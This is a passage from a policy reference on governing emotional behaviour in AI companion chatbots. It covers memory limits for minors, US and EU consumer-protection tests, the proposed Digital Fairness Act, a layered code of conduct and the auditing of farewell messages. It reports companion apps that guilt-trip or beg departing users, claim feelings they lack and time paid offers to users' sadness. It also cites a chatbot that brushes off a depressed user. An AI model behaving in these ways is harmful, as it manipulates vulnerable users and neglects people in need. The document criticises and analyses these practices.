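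The KIDS Act has such an exception. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, or analysis of them, except where necessary for safety. Both the allergy and the suicidal message would probably qualify. The limit is otherwise broader than New York's, because it isn't restricted to health and personal matters. A maths tutoring chatbot that remembered which fractions a pupil found hard could break the European rule by default, while in New York its provider could argue that this information isn't personal.

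California's SB 1119 turns persistent memory off for children by default. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of companion-chatbot legislation describes such memory as using information or analysis from earlier conversations in later ones. Because the setting is a default, a family could apparently turn memory on for a tutor and leave it off for a companion. A bill in the US Congress would let chatbots use only recently collected data to personalise their responses to a minor, according to the *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager* from Senator Markey's office.

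To use the European exception, an operator has to keep some of the child's most sensitive statements, because a chatbot can't recall a warning sign that its operator has deleted. But if the operator kept every conversation in case one became relevant, the limit would do little for privacy. A code could instead let the operator keep a short safety record, separate from the companion's ordinary memory. The record might include a peanut allergy for as long as the child uses the app and a suicidal statement for a few weeks. The companion could use this record to warn the child about peanuts or ask whether she is safe, but never to greet her with "I've been thinking about what you told me last night".

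## How consumer-protection law treats emotional influence

American chatbot laws do little for an adult whose companion chatbot pleads with him to stay, but general consumer law protects people of any age. Although legislators wrote it with salespeople and advertisements in mind, it applies to nearly every business that deals with the public. Someone drafting a code of conduct can borrow its tests, along with decades of decisions about what they mean.

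### The American tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has separate tests for deception and unfairness, and a practice that meets either one is illegal. Under the FTC's policy statement of 1983, a practice is deceptive if:

- it involves a statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead consumers;
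- a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances could be misled; and
- the point is "material", which means it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct regarding it.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. If the company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the seriously ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

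Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. Emotional harm is difficult to fit under this test because the injury must be "substantial". In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It left room for extreme cases, and cited the law against debt collectors harassing people with late-night calls.

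### The European tests

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies even to companies outside the EU if they target consumers there. A practice is **misleading** if it gives false information about matters such as a product's main characteristics or price, presents correct facts in a deceptive way, or leaves out something important people need to know. It is **aggressive** if it significantly impairs people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A general clause covers other practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour and fall short of "professional diligence", the care and good faith people can reasonably expect from a business.

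A practice is misleading or aggressive only if it is also likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as buying, paying or cancelling, that they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and careful, but if a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the standard becomes the average member of that group.

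The Directive also blacklists certain practices regardless of their effect, including explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if the consumer doesn't buy. A companion chatbot that says "they'll delete me if you don't renew" makes almost the same appeal to guilt, but it has no livelihood, so a regulator would probably have to treat the message as an aggressive or misleading practice instead.

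### Three acts under the four main tests

Suppose one chatbot tells a user it will miss her, another offers a paid upgrade when a user is sad, and a third flatters a user to keep her talking.

| Act | Deception (US) | Unfairness (US) | Misleading practice (EU) | Aggressive practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll miss you" | Only if a reasonable user might believe it | Unlikely, since the injury is small | Only if the average user might believe it | Possible if the pleading is persistent |
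| Upgrade offered to a sad user | Unlikely if the offer is accurate | Possible, but the user can decline | Unlikely if the offer is accurate | Likeliest, if the sadness is serious and the company knows of it |
| Flattery | Mainly if the company advertised honest answers | Possible after a serious loss | Mainly if the company advertised honest answers | Unlikely |

#### "I'll miss you"

A company accused of deception would reply that no reasonable adult thinks a chatbot can miss anyone. This defence has some support, since most of the British teenagers McStay and Bakir surveyed knew that AI cannot feel. It is weaker if the company advertises its companion as having a soul or aims its advertising at lonely people.

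However, the message may influence people who don't believe it, much as a film can make people cry over a fictional character. The tests for deception and misleading practices don't cover this because they require a false impression. The test for aggressive practices could, because it concerns pressure. A company arguably has power over a woman who has confided in its companion every night for a year. One "I'll miss you" would hardly impair her freedom to cancel, but ten more messages arguing with her might.

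These tests are harder to apply when a user is only saying goodnight and has nothing to buy or cancel. American law can cover the use of a free product, since "conduct regarding" a product includes using it, but unfairness still requires substantial injury. In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds. The FTC can add up small injuries to many people, and if a million users each lost 82 seconds in one night, the total would be about 22,800 hours. A company would answer that lost minutes aren't an injury and that anyone can close an app. In Europe, the Commission's 2021 guidance makes the tests easier to apply by treating continued use of a service as a transactional decision, but it isn't binding.

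#### The upgrade for a sad user

If an AI companion offers a lonely man a subscription at 11 p.m. and describes it accurately, a regulator could still argue that the company deceived him by omitting why the offer came at that moment. A court might well find that a stretch. An unfairness claim looks more promising because he may lose money. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness covers undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, but its example is selling fraudulent cures to cancer patients, and the case is much weaker when the product is genuine and the man could ignore the offer.

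The European rules on aggressive practices fit better. In deciding whether a trader used undue influence, a court considers whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A death in the family could easily qualify, but an empty weekend might not. Proving knowledge could also be difficult. If the operator's software had labelled the man "lonely" and triggered the offer, the log would be good evidence. If a language model had learned that offers sell well after sad messages, perhaps nobody at the company would know. A code should therefore forbid timing offers by emotion, whether or not anyone was aware of it.

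#### Flattery

Rules on deception concern decisions about the product, so they don't easily cover flattery such as "You have a rare mind", which is an opinion about the user. A company faces more legal risk when it advertises honesty. If it sells a writing assistant as a source of frank criticism, and the assistant tells every user that their novel is ready for publishers, the company has misdescribed its product.

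The worst harm from flattery may come from decisions unrelated to the product. A man who leaves his job to sell candles because an assistant praised his plan loses his income, which is far more than his subscription fee. That loss is substantial enough for an unfairness case, but the company would argue that he could have avoided it by asking someone else. Under the EU's general clause, a regulator could instead cite IEEE 7014.1, which recommends against sycophancy, as evidence of what a diligent company would do.

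### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the existing tests and blacklist, and adds rules on dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), addictive design and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

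*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text expressly counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A company could then no longer defend a chatbot's manipulative goodnight message by saying that the user bought nothing. A regulator would still have to show that the message was likely to keep people using the service.

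#### Manipulative interfaces and the blacklist

Article 10 would ban designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms, and a private conversation with an AI companion might not take place on one. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A company might still argue that an interface consists of buttons and menus, and that a chatbot's replies are the service itself. The word "operating" seems broad enough to include what appears in the chat window, but a code can avoid the argument by referring to replies as well as screens.

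Certain designs would be illegal in all circumstances. Two days before publication, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that a draft listed ten such designs, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Depending on its wording, a ban on fake notifications might cover a false message from an AI companion, such as "I waited for you all morning".

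The Commission could add designs to the new part of the blacklist without a full legislative procedure. This would be useful for emotional manipulation, because researchers keep finding new forms of it. If the Commission blacklisted new ways of inducing users to stay after they say goodbye, regulators would no longer have to prove their effect case by case.

#### Addictive features

The proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off features such as endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage further purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

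A companion app could easily let users turn off daily rewards or notifications. But the companion's affection may be what keeps people attached, and a user can't turn that off without losing what she came for. A more useful setting might stop the companion from acting hurt when she leaves, while letting it stay friendly.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the proposal for leaving too much of the work to users. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that had asked in February for a stronger rule. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) called for features that reward spending time or money to be off by default, and for addictive design to be presumed unfair when it uses emotional profiling. Her criticism is convincing for AI companions, because someone who has become dependent on one is unlikely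 to look for a setting that makes it less absorbing.

#### Vulnerability and emotional state

In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission says that unfair digital practices threaten consumers' mental and physical wellbeing as well as their economic interests. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf. But an agent that books a flight raises different problems from a companion that comforts someone. The reworded test of vulnerability has more to do with emotional state.

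The current Directive treats consumers as vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, a list that fits a grieving but healthy adult poorly. Article 5(3) of the proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds any particular misfortune or situation serious enough to cloud a consumer's judgement. This addition comes from the existing rules on aggressive practices. Including it in Article 5(3) would allow a regulator to judge a misleading message by its effect on recently bereaved people, for example, even if the average consumer would see through it. Ordinary loneliness or a bad day at work would probably still not be serious enough.

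Consumer and research groups wanted broader changes. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposed redefining the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. It also proposed making businesses prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project, proposed making the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" a breach of professional diligence. Shifting the burden of proof would help most with emotional targeting, because users can't see why an offer arrived at 11 p.m.

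#### Limits on profiling

Article 12 would ban advertising targeted through profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses the GDPR's special categories of data. An advertiser could not target someone because software had inferred that she was depressed, since that inference is health data. The ban would usually not cover targeting based on an inference that she was bored or lonely.

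The omission seems deliberate. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain it. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that the Commission's earlier review of consumer law had already identified the problem of targeting that exploits personal problems or negative mental states.

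The missing ban matters more now that chatbots carry advertising. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that advertising gives AI companies the same incentives that degraded social media, and that the risks are much harder for users and regulators to detect in AI. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, many of them for emotional support. A code that bans advertising based on mood would fill this gap.

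Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Raising the price for a man known to be in mourning could break this rule, but offering him the usual price when he is most distressed would not. Neither article requires traders to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also gives operators a reason not to record signs of vulnerability that their models have clearly detected.

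### What five companion apps do

The legal tests depend on what products do. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, May 2026) evaluates five companion apps as they were in November 2025. These were the most-used apps, from a list of more than 130, that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character.

A researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone. The researcher created an account and a character, explored the free features, bought in-app currency and a subscription, and then went through the steps to cancel the subscription. The script also included leaving each app unused for 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. For the later stages, two researchers independently marked up recordings of each app, then compared notes. They counted a design as a dark pattern if it manipulated information or choices to benefit the designer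 at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not anyone intended this.

They recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved information, such as hidden prices or false claims, 100 involved how the app presented choices, and 89 were of other kinds. For each app, the table gives the counts for the first two kinds, how often the app presented its character as having inner states such as emotions or hunger, and how it responded when the researchers said they were going to unsubscribe and delete it.

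| App | Information | Choices | Inner states | Response to a user who is leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 23 | Asked what was making the user want to cancel |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 9 | Begged the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 14 | Sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 7 | "Why would you do that?" |
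| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 8 | Sent a slightly guilt-inducing message in which the character walked away |

Each response is a single message, so the table can't show how often an app behaves this way. The counts don't measure illegality either. About half of the patterns involving choices were uneven presentation, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X", which many ordinary apps also have. The researchers disagreed about 12% of the "other" patterns, for example over whether a character thanking a user for a purchase was a dark pattern. They also saw only what a new user sees, and companions may behave differently after a year.

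The more distinctive designs use the relationship to make money. Replika put the character's picture in the background of its subscription screens, and the character expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Paradot announced that the companion was forming memories, then asked the user to pay to view them. It also advertised a "more emotionally aware" companion as a benefit of upgrading. Replika, Linky and Paradot scored the relationship in levels, which unlocked features such as greater intimacy.

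Existing law could apply to several of these designs. "More emotionally aware" is a claim about a product's characteristics, so a regulator can ask for evidence. Hiding the need to pay until someone is curious looks like a misleading omission. All five apps used virtual money, which makes it harder to keep track of spending, and Article 14 of the Digital Fairness Act would require them to show prices in real money as well. It is much less clear that a relationship score breaks any current rule, but a code could forbid making affection depend on payment or daily use.

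#### Terms of service and recommendations

The terms of all five apps implied that users alone are responsible for how the service works, what the chatbot says and their own safety. Every app except HiWaifu specified the law of a particular place or required arbitration there: California for Replika and Paradot, Maryland for Nomi and Singapore for Linky. Rauh and colleagues consider this incompatible with EU consumer rights. Every app except Replika allowed the company to change the terms immediately and without notice. This is a serious problem for users attached to a companion, because the company could withdraw features they rely on and they would have agreed to it in advance.

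Rauh and colleagues recommend that regulators use existing consumer and data-protection law now, since manipulating people into paying is not new. They want the Digital Fairness Act to extend the lists of unfair terms and practices to generative AI, and they want app stores to better protect customers from the apps they offer. They would also classify AI services with significant potential to form relationships as high-risk under the AI Act, with safety assessments before release and mandatory incident reporting afterwards. High-risk status would fill the gap for text-only companions, but it would be a heavy burden for a general assistant that some users happen to befriend.

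They also ask whether some dark patterns break the AI Act's ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when a technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it might cover a companion that isolates a suicidal user but not one that keeps a user chatting for an extra minute after they try to say goodnight.

### What a code adds

Some clauses in an emotional code repeat consumer law, which already prohibits companies from advertising abilities their AI companions lack, concealing subscription prices or harassing people into renewing. Repeating these rules can still help, because a designer will find "never say you'll be deleted if the user cancels" easier to follow than a ban on undue influence.

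A code that bans prolonging goodbyes goes further than consumer law. A consumer regulator generally has to show that a message was likely to affect a consumer's decision and, in a US unfairness case, that the injury was substantial. Under the code, sending the message is itself a breach, so an auditor needs only the transcript. A rule against an AI claiming to have feelings also goes further, because it protects people who are moved by the claim even though they don't believe it. Codes can also require things that consumer law barely addresses, such as correcting a sad user's false belief or responding well to someone in crisis.

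A company that publicly adopts a code may also make it enforceable. The EU Directive treats it as misleading for a trader to say it is bound by a code and then break a firm, verifiable commitment in it, if this is likely to affect consumers' decisions. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as deceptive too. A promise such as "after you say goodbye, our companion will not try to keep you talking, except to check that you are safe" is specific enough to test, whereas "We care about your wellbeing" is too vague. A company could avoid this liability by following the code without announcing it, so organisations that buy chatbots should insist that suppliers publish their commitment.

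## Combining the rules in layers

A company can promise that none of its products will try to keep users talking after they say goodbye, but it needs different rules on warmth for different products. Someone who tells a companion app about a terrible day probably hopes for more than one polite sentence. If he mentions it to his bank's assistant while asking about an overdraft, and the assistant invites him to say more, he may wonder whether his answer will affect the overdraft. An exam tutor that consoles a pupil at length for every wrong answer uses up her revision time.

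Drafters can avoid this by layering rules, with a few for every system and more for particular places, roles and people. They then have to decide which rule applies when two conflict.

### How the role changes the rules

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that they must change the topic and that he should seek help elsewhere. This reply would seem like a fault in a wellness app that screens people for mental-health problems. Earp and colleagues think it might seem like a sensible limit in a maths tutor or a financial adviser. They are probably too generous to the tutor, because a man who says he is depressed and doesn't know what to do needs at least a phone number for help, whichever product he is using. Some rules should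 therefore stay the same in every role.

Their model describes relationships by four functions. Care means helping someone according to need, without expecting a return. Transaction means fair exchange, hierarchy means unequal authority, and mating covers sex and romance. People expect some of these functions in a given relationship and reject others. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) describes an American sample in which people expected strong care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. Such expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. For example, people judged it worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships where they expected more care, such as friendship.

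For AI systems, the model suggests different duties in different roles:

- A **tutor** combines care with some authority. Earp and colleagues would let it give limited emotional support but stop it from becoming a friend, especially to a child.
- A **therapist** needs strict boundaries, so that the user doesn't confuse treatment with friendship or romance.
- A **partner** may offer romance, but its maker should explain that it feels no desire, avoid encouraging unhealthy dependence, and help users who become too attached.

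Reinecke and colleagues point out that respecting privacy may also mean different things for an AI partner, therapist or work assistant. If people confide more in an AI they regard as a friend, an employer that installs a friendly chatbot may need stricter data protection than one that installs a formal one.

The model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues note that these expectations may be wrong. Users might expect an AI girlfriend to be jealous, but that doesn't justify building a jealous one. The comparison with human roles also leaves out the company behind the chatbot. Parents who can no longer afford a nanny will still try to prepare their child for the change because they care about the child. A company that withdraws an AI companion has no such built-in concern for the user, so the rules for a role have to bind the operator as well as the chatbot.

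### Layered codes and proposals

The IEEE standards already have two layers. IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) describes 7014.1 as a "domain-specific extension" of IEEE 7014, which contains the general principles. Parks and colleagues propose evaluating systems at two levels: each system would have to meet a minimum standard for each specific use and would also get a general score for emotional intelligence. They want both because a model with a good average could still fail badly where safety matters most.

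*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts systems by the depth of the relationship, from Tier 0, where people use the AI as a tool, to Tier 3, where they form a deep bond with it. A system that combines persistent memory, emotional mirroring and a consistent persona belongs in Tier 2 or above. Because this test depends on features the company built, a company couldn't escape the rules for companions by calling its product a productivity assistant.

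Intuition Robotics has written a code for a single role. Its product, ElliQ, is a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code. Two of the paper's authors work for the company, one as its chief executive. The code limits how often ElliQ starts a conversation each day, bans using the relationship to sell extra products, and requires the user's explicit permission before sharing data. If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ needs the user's agreement before promoting it. The code also layers its rules. The user's wishes come first in most matters, but the user can't remove the ban on ElliQ opening or managing financial data.

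The most detailed proposal, *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), concerns vulnerability and criticises two common approaches. It argues that restricting everyone removes real benefits and may push users towards less regulated models, and that protecting listed groups fails because no list is complete and the groups overlap. Its example is a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for older, ill and isolated people could all apply to her and conflict.

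Xu and colleagues would look at her situation instead, meaning her present state, what she is discussing, how her relationship with the system is developing, and what the product is designed to do. They distinguish five kinds of vulnerable situation:

| Situation | How empathy can do harm |
|---|---|
| Physical | Soothing words delay someone who needs urgent help |
| Emotional | Endless reassurance makes the user need more of it |
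| Cognitive | Sympathetic agreement seems to confirm a false belief |
| Autonomy | The user gradually stops making her own decisions |
| Relational | The system becomes easier than people and replaces them |

Groups still matter in this proposal. Being a child raises the starting level of protection, since thousands of ordinary conversations could shape a child's idea of a relationship without producing any warning sign. But group membership alone should not determine the response. As the proposal puts it, "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do." It concedes that current systems cannot reliably recognise situations this well, so a code also needs some cruder rules.

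### A scheme with five layers

The choice of the five layers below, their order and the rule of precedence are this reference's own. The third layer draws on Earp and colleagues, the fourth draws on Xu and colleagues, and the model of a general code with specific additions comes from the IEEE standards.

| Layer | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibitions for every system | The code's drafters | Never use guilt to stop a user from leaving |
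| 2. The law of the place | Legislators and regulators | In New York, never suggest to a minor that the chatbot has human emotions |
| 3. The system's role | The operator, in a public declaration | An exam tutor acknowledges frustration in one sentence, then returns to the question |
| 4. The user's age and vulnerability | The drafters, with clinical advice | Don't hurry a recently bereaved user towards practical advice |
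| 5. The user's own settings | The user | Don't remember earlier conversations |

A lower layer may tighten a higher one but never loosen it. To put this precisely, let P₁ be everything the first layer permits, P₂ everything the second permits, and so on. The system may do only what all five permit:

Permitted conduct = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃ ∩ P₄ ∩ P₅

Each further layer can only remove options from this set. Duties work the same way, because a duty to give a crisis number rules out every reply that doesn't contain one.

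Sometimes no option satisfies every layer. A user might set her app to keep nothing she writes, while the law requires the operator to keep a record of crisis referrals. The operator should then override whichever conflicting rule is in the lowest layer, here her setting, but only as far as necessary. It should also tell her about the exception when she chooses the setting.

A code's own prohibitions, which form the first layer, rank above the law. The two will rarely conflict, since few statutes order a company to manipulate its users. If a government did demand something the first layer forbids, such as a list of users whose conversations showed anger at its leaders, the code would require the company to challenge the order or leave the market.

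The first layer should be short. Besides the ban on guilt, it could forbid basing sales or advertising on inferred emotions, claiming to be human or to have feelings (outside agreed fiction), and failing to offer a way to get help when a user shows signs of suicide risk. These rules ban particular conduct rather than warmth or whole subjects, so they avoid most of what Xu and colleagues dislike about uniform restriction.

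A harder problem is that restrictions can accumulate. If the grieving 78-year-old triggers three sets of protective rules, and each removes something the companion may do, she may be left with a companion that can hardly talk to her. Xu and colleagues warn that applying the strictest rule turns "compound vulnerability into compound restriction". The remedy is to write the fourth layer as instructions about how to respond. "Let her talk about her husband before offering advice" and "treat chest pain as an emergency" can both apply without preventing the system from talking to her. The operator should also follow the safeguards Xu and colleagues propose: infer only what the reply requires, let the assessment expire, let the user dispute it, and match any intervention to the severity of the risk.

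The fifth layer lets users control both detection and warmth. *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral dissertation from Leiden University, argues that people have a moral right to manage how easily others can read their emotions. Many of the ChatGPT users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed preferred empathy on personal subjects, and some wanted less of it with practical advice. They also asked to control when and how a chatbot shows empathy. One setting could therefore turn off sympathy during work, and another could turn off every emotional inference except the check for danger.

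### One message in three settings

Suppose three people in New York in 2027 each type "Nobody would notice if I disappeared". One is an adult using his bank's assistant, another is an adult using a companion app, and the third is a 15-year-old girl using the same app. The table shows what the scheme would allow.

| | Bank's assistant, adult | Companion app, adult | Companion app, aged 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
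| **Detect** | Danger in this conversation only | Danger, plus signs of dependence over several weeks | The same, but the operator acts on weaker signs |
| **Say** | Brief concern, a direct question about suicide, a crisis number | The same, then a longer conversation if he wants one | The same as the bank, plus encouragement to tell a trusted adult; no claim of feeling or friendship |
| **Store** | An anonymous count of alerts; nothing in his customer file | A short safety record for a few weeks, separate from ordinary memory | The same record, though the law may limit its use the next day |
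| **Escalate** | Offer a trained member of staff | Trained reviewer if a second check confirms the risk; emergency services only for immediate danger | The same, plus a parent or other adult if the danger is serious and telling them is safe |

The message could express loneliness, a suicidal thought or, from the bank's customer, just annoyance at waiting 40 minutes for a reply. The first layer doesn't require the system to guess correctly. In all three cases it could answer, "That sounds painful. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you are, you can call or text 988 now." The number 988 is the American crisis line. The question and the number come early because, as Xu and colleagues warn, a chatbot can soothe someone so well that they put off getting help.

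A separate classifier can run the check. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites one that Anthropic uses to look for signs of self-harm and display sources of help. The paper notes that such protection may create its own privacy problems, so the scheme restricts what each operator may keep.

#### The bank's customer

New York's chatbot laws probably don't cover a bank's customer-service assistant, so only the first layer requires it to respond to the danger. The third layer keeps the response short. The assistant shouldn't ask about his childhood, but it can offer to connect him to a trained employee. It must also keep his message from anyone who decides on loans.

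The fourth layer adds context. If he has just asked how to transfer all his savings to his sister, the message is more alarming, and the assistant should immediately offer to connect him with the employee. The bank knows his name and address, so it could send the police, but it should do so only if he describes an immediate danger, because most alerts will be false. In the fifth layer, a setting for brief answers could shorten the expression of concern but not remove the number.

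#### The adult on the companion app

New York requires the operator to have a crisis protocol, but the state's stricter rules don't apply once the operator has established that the user is an adult.

The first layer rules out the obvious reply for a companion, "I would notice. I'd be heartbroken," because the companion would be claiming a feeling and giving him a reason to depend on it. The companion role permits a longer conversation, in which the system can ask what happened and who he wishes would notice. If he has left memory on and mentioned last week that he enjoys talking to his sister, the system can suggest calling her tonight. If he has written something similar every night for a month, the fourth layer calls for a more direct conversation about getting help from people.

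Suppose he has also asked the app to refuse to chat after midnight, and he sends the message at one in the morning. His setting tightens the rules, and the app should normally respect it. But the first layer still applies, so the app has to answer him.

#### The 15-year-old

For the girl, the second layer removes most of what makes the app a companion. The app can't imply that it is her friend or has feelings, so even "I'm glad you told me" is risky. "That sounds painful" is safer because it responds directly to her message. The law also forbids encouraging secrecy, and the code goes further by having the app ask whether there is an adult she trusts.

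New York's laws, as described here, don't require the operator to alert a parent. The fourth layer could add this duty, modelled on California's coming rule on serious and immediate danger. But a parent may be the reason she wants to disappear, so the app should ask her whether it is safe to contact a parent, and offer a school counsellor or a crisis line if it isn't.

A message from the app the next day asking how she is would help. If New York's limit on memory prevents this, as it might, trained staff could follow up instead. The fifth layer lets her turn off notifications, for example, but she can't turn on the adult version or turn off the crisis check.

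### Who decides what suits a culture

The scheme puts culture in the third layer, below the law, rather than in a separate layer, because custom affects how a system carries out its role. A bank's assistant might use more formal language in Japan than in Brazil, where people often use first names early, even at work, according to Chavan and colleagues. The IEEE Global Initiative gives the example of small talk, which seems friendly in some communities and insincere in others.

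Culture can also change what people expect from a role. According to Earp and colleagues, neighbours in a rural Chinese farming community may look after one another without keeping track of favours, while neighbours in a city apartment block may expect very little of each other. People's ideas about an AI companion's duties could vary just as much.

Under the rule of precedence, custom can change the wording, formality and directness of a reply, but can't remove a protection. Where families treat suicidal thoughts as shameful, for example, the system must still ask about them, though it may do so more discreetly. The Global Initiative recommended that systems identify how their values differ from those of the people they deal with, and adapt. Following this literally would be dangerous, because a system that adopted a user's values might agree with a controlling husband that his wife shouldn't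 see her friends.

Someone must choose the local defaults, and Chavan and colleagues fear that a few large companies will choose them for the whole world. They recommend involving anthropologists and local community experts. Reinecke and colleagues plan to survey what people expect of AI in different roles. The results would provide evidence, though they can hide disagreement between generations or leave out a minority. An operator could publish defaults chosen with a local panel and let each user change the style, so that a Japanese woman in Berlin could choose the manner she prefers. The operator should repeat the survey periodically, because the Global Initiative also warned that long use of these systems could change local customs, particularly among children.

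### Whether adults may opt out

A strict rule against loosening seems to treat adults like children. A widower may know that his AI companion feels nothing and still want to hear "I love you" every night.

The scheme can accommodate an adult who wants a fictional romance if the higher layer offers that choice. For example, the first layer could forbid the AI to declare love except in fiction that an adult has requested. Requesting such fiction doesn't loosen the rule, because the rule already allows it. Drafters therefore have to decide in advance which protections are defaults that adults can change and which are fixed.

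One good reason for fixed protections is that consent can be weak evidence of what someone wants. Xu and colleagues point out that a user who has gradually handed over her decisions to a system may be entirely satisfied. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), which examines romantic AI platforms, calls for new ways of obtaining consent that account for emotional dependency and the fact that a company can't undo training a model on someone's conversations. This supports keeping intimate conversations out of training by default and asking for permission at a calm moment.

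Where the law allows, adults could reasonably choose a companion that shows more affection, remembers them for longer or reminds them less often that it is a machine. These choices should expire after some months unless the user renews them. Users should not be able to waive the crisis check or the ban on making them feel guilty for leaving. The crisis check protects them when their judgement may be at its worst, and users who want to feel missed can get that from a story without the app obstructing them when they try to leave.

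### When the role changes in mid-conversation

General-purpose assistants fit the third layer badly. Someone may ask ChatGPT to correct a spreadsheet, mention that the figures are for her divorce, and spend the next hour talking about her marriage. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) observes that the rules on emotional harm mostly concern companion chatbots and omit the many other systems that can affect how users feel.

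Earp and colleagues suggest giving such a system a clear primary role and a few limited secondary ones. They also suggest that companies declare these roles publicly and ask users in surveys which role they think the system plays. The surveys could show that a declaration is out of date, for example if a third of users call a declared work assistant their best friend.

The rules that apply should change during a conversation to match what the user is doing. If a user working on a spreadsheet starts talking about her marriage, the assistant can become warmer, but it also takes on a companion's duties, such as not encouraging her to rely only on it. When she returns to the spreadsheet, it should stop offering sympathy unless she raises the subject again.

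When an assistant changes roles, the duties of the old role should last longer than its permissions, because the riskiest change is from an intimate role to a commercial one. Earp and colleagues worry that developers could use companions to influence what people buy or how they vote. Suppose the woman asks, after an hour of comfort, whether she can afford to keep the house. The assistant may help with the calculation, but the ban on selling to a companion's user should still apply, so it should not recommend a lender that pays its operator. If she wants to compare loans, it can suggest a new conversation that doesn't use what she said about her marriage.

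## Testing whether a system keeps the rules

A company can announce a rule against coaxing users to stay without changing its product. To find out whether a companion app follows the rule, an auditor has to say goodbye to it several hundred times and judge the replies. The auditor needs a definition of coaxing that independent reviewers would apply in the same way, and some reason to think real users get similar replies.

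### Turning a rule into a test

The rule on goodbyes forbids new inducements to stay, apart from a safety check, so the auditor must first define "inducement". In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that people who evaluate AI often skip this step and leave graders to apply their own idea of a word such as "empathy". They propose writing a concept as a set of patterns with slots to fill, and giving precise criteria or examples for each value a slot can take.

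For farewells, the pattern could be "a reply to a departing user that contains [an inducement]", where the inducement could be guilt, a hint at something the user will miss, a new question, or a failure to acknowledge the goodbye. "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow" would pass, but "Sleep well! Did your sister ever ring back?" would fail, however friendly it sounds, because it invites an answer.

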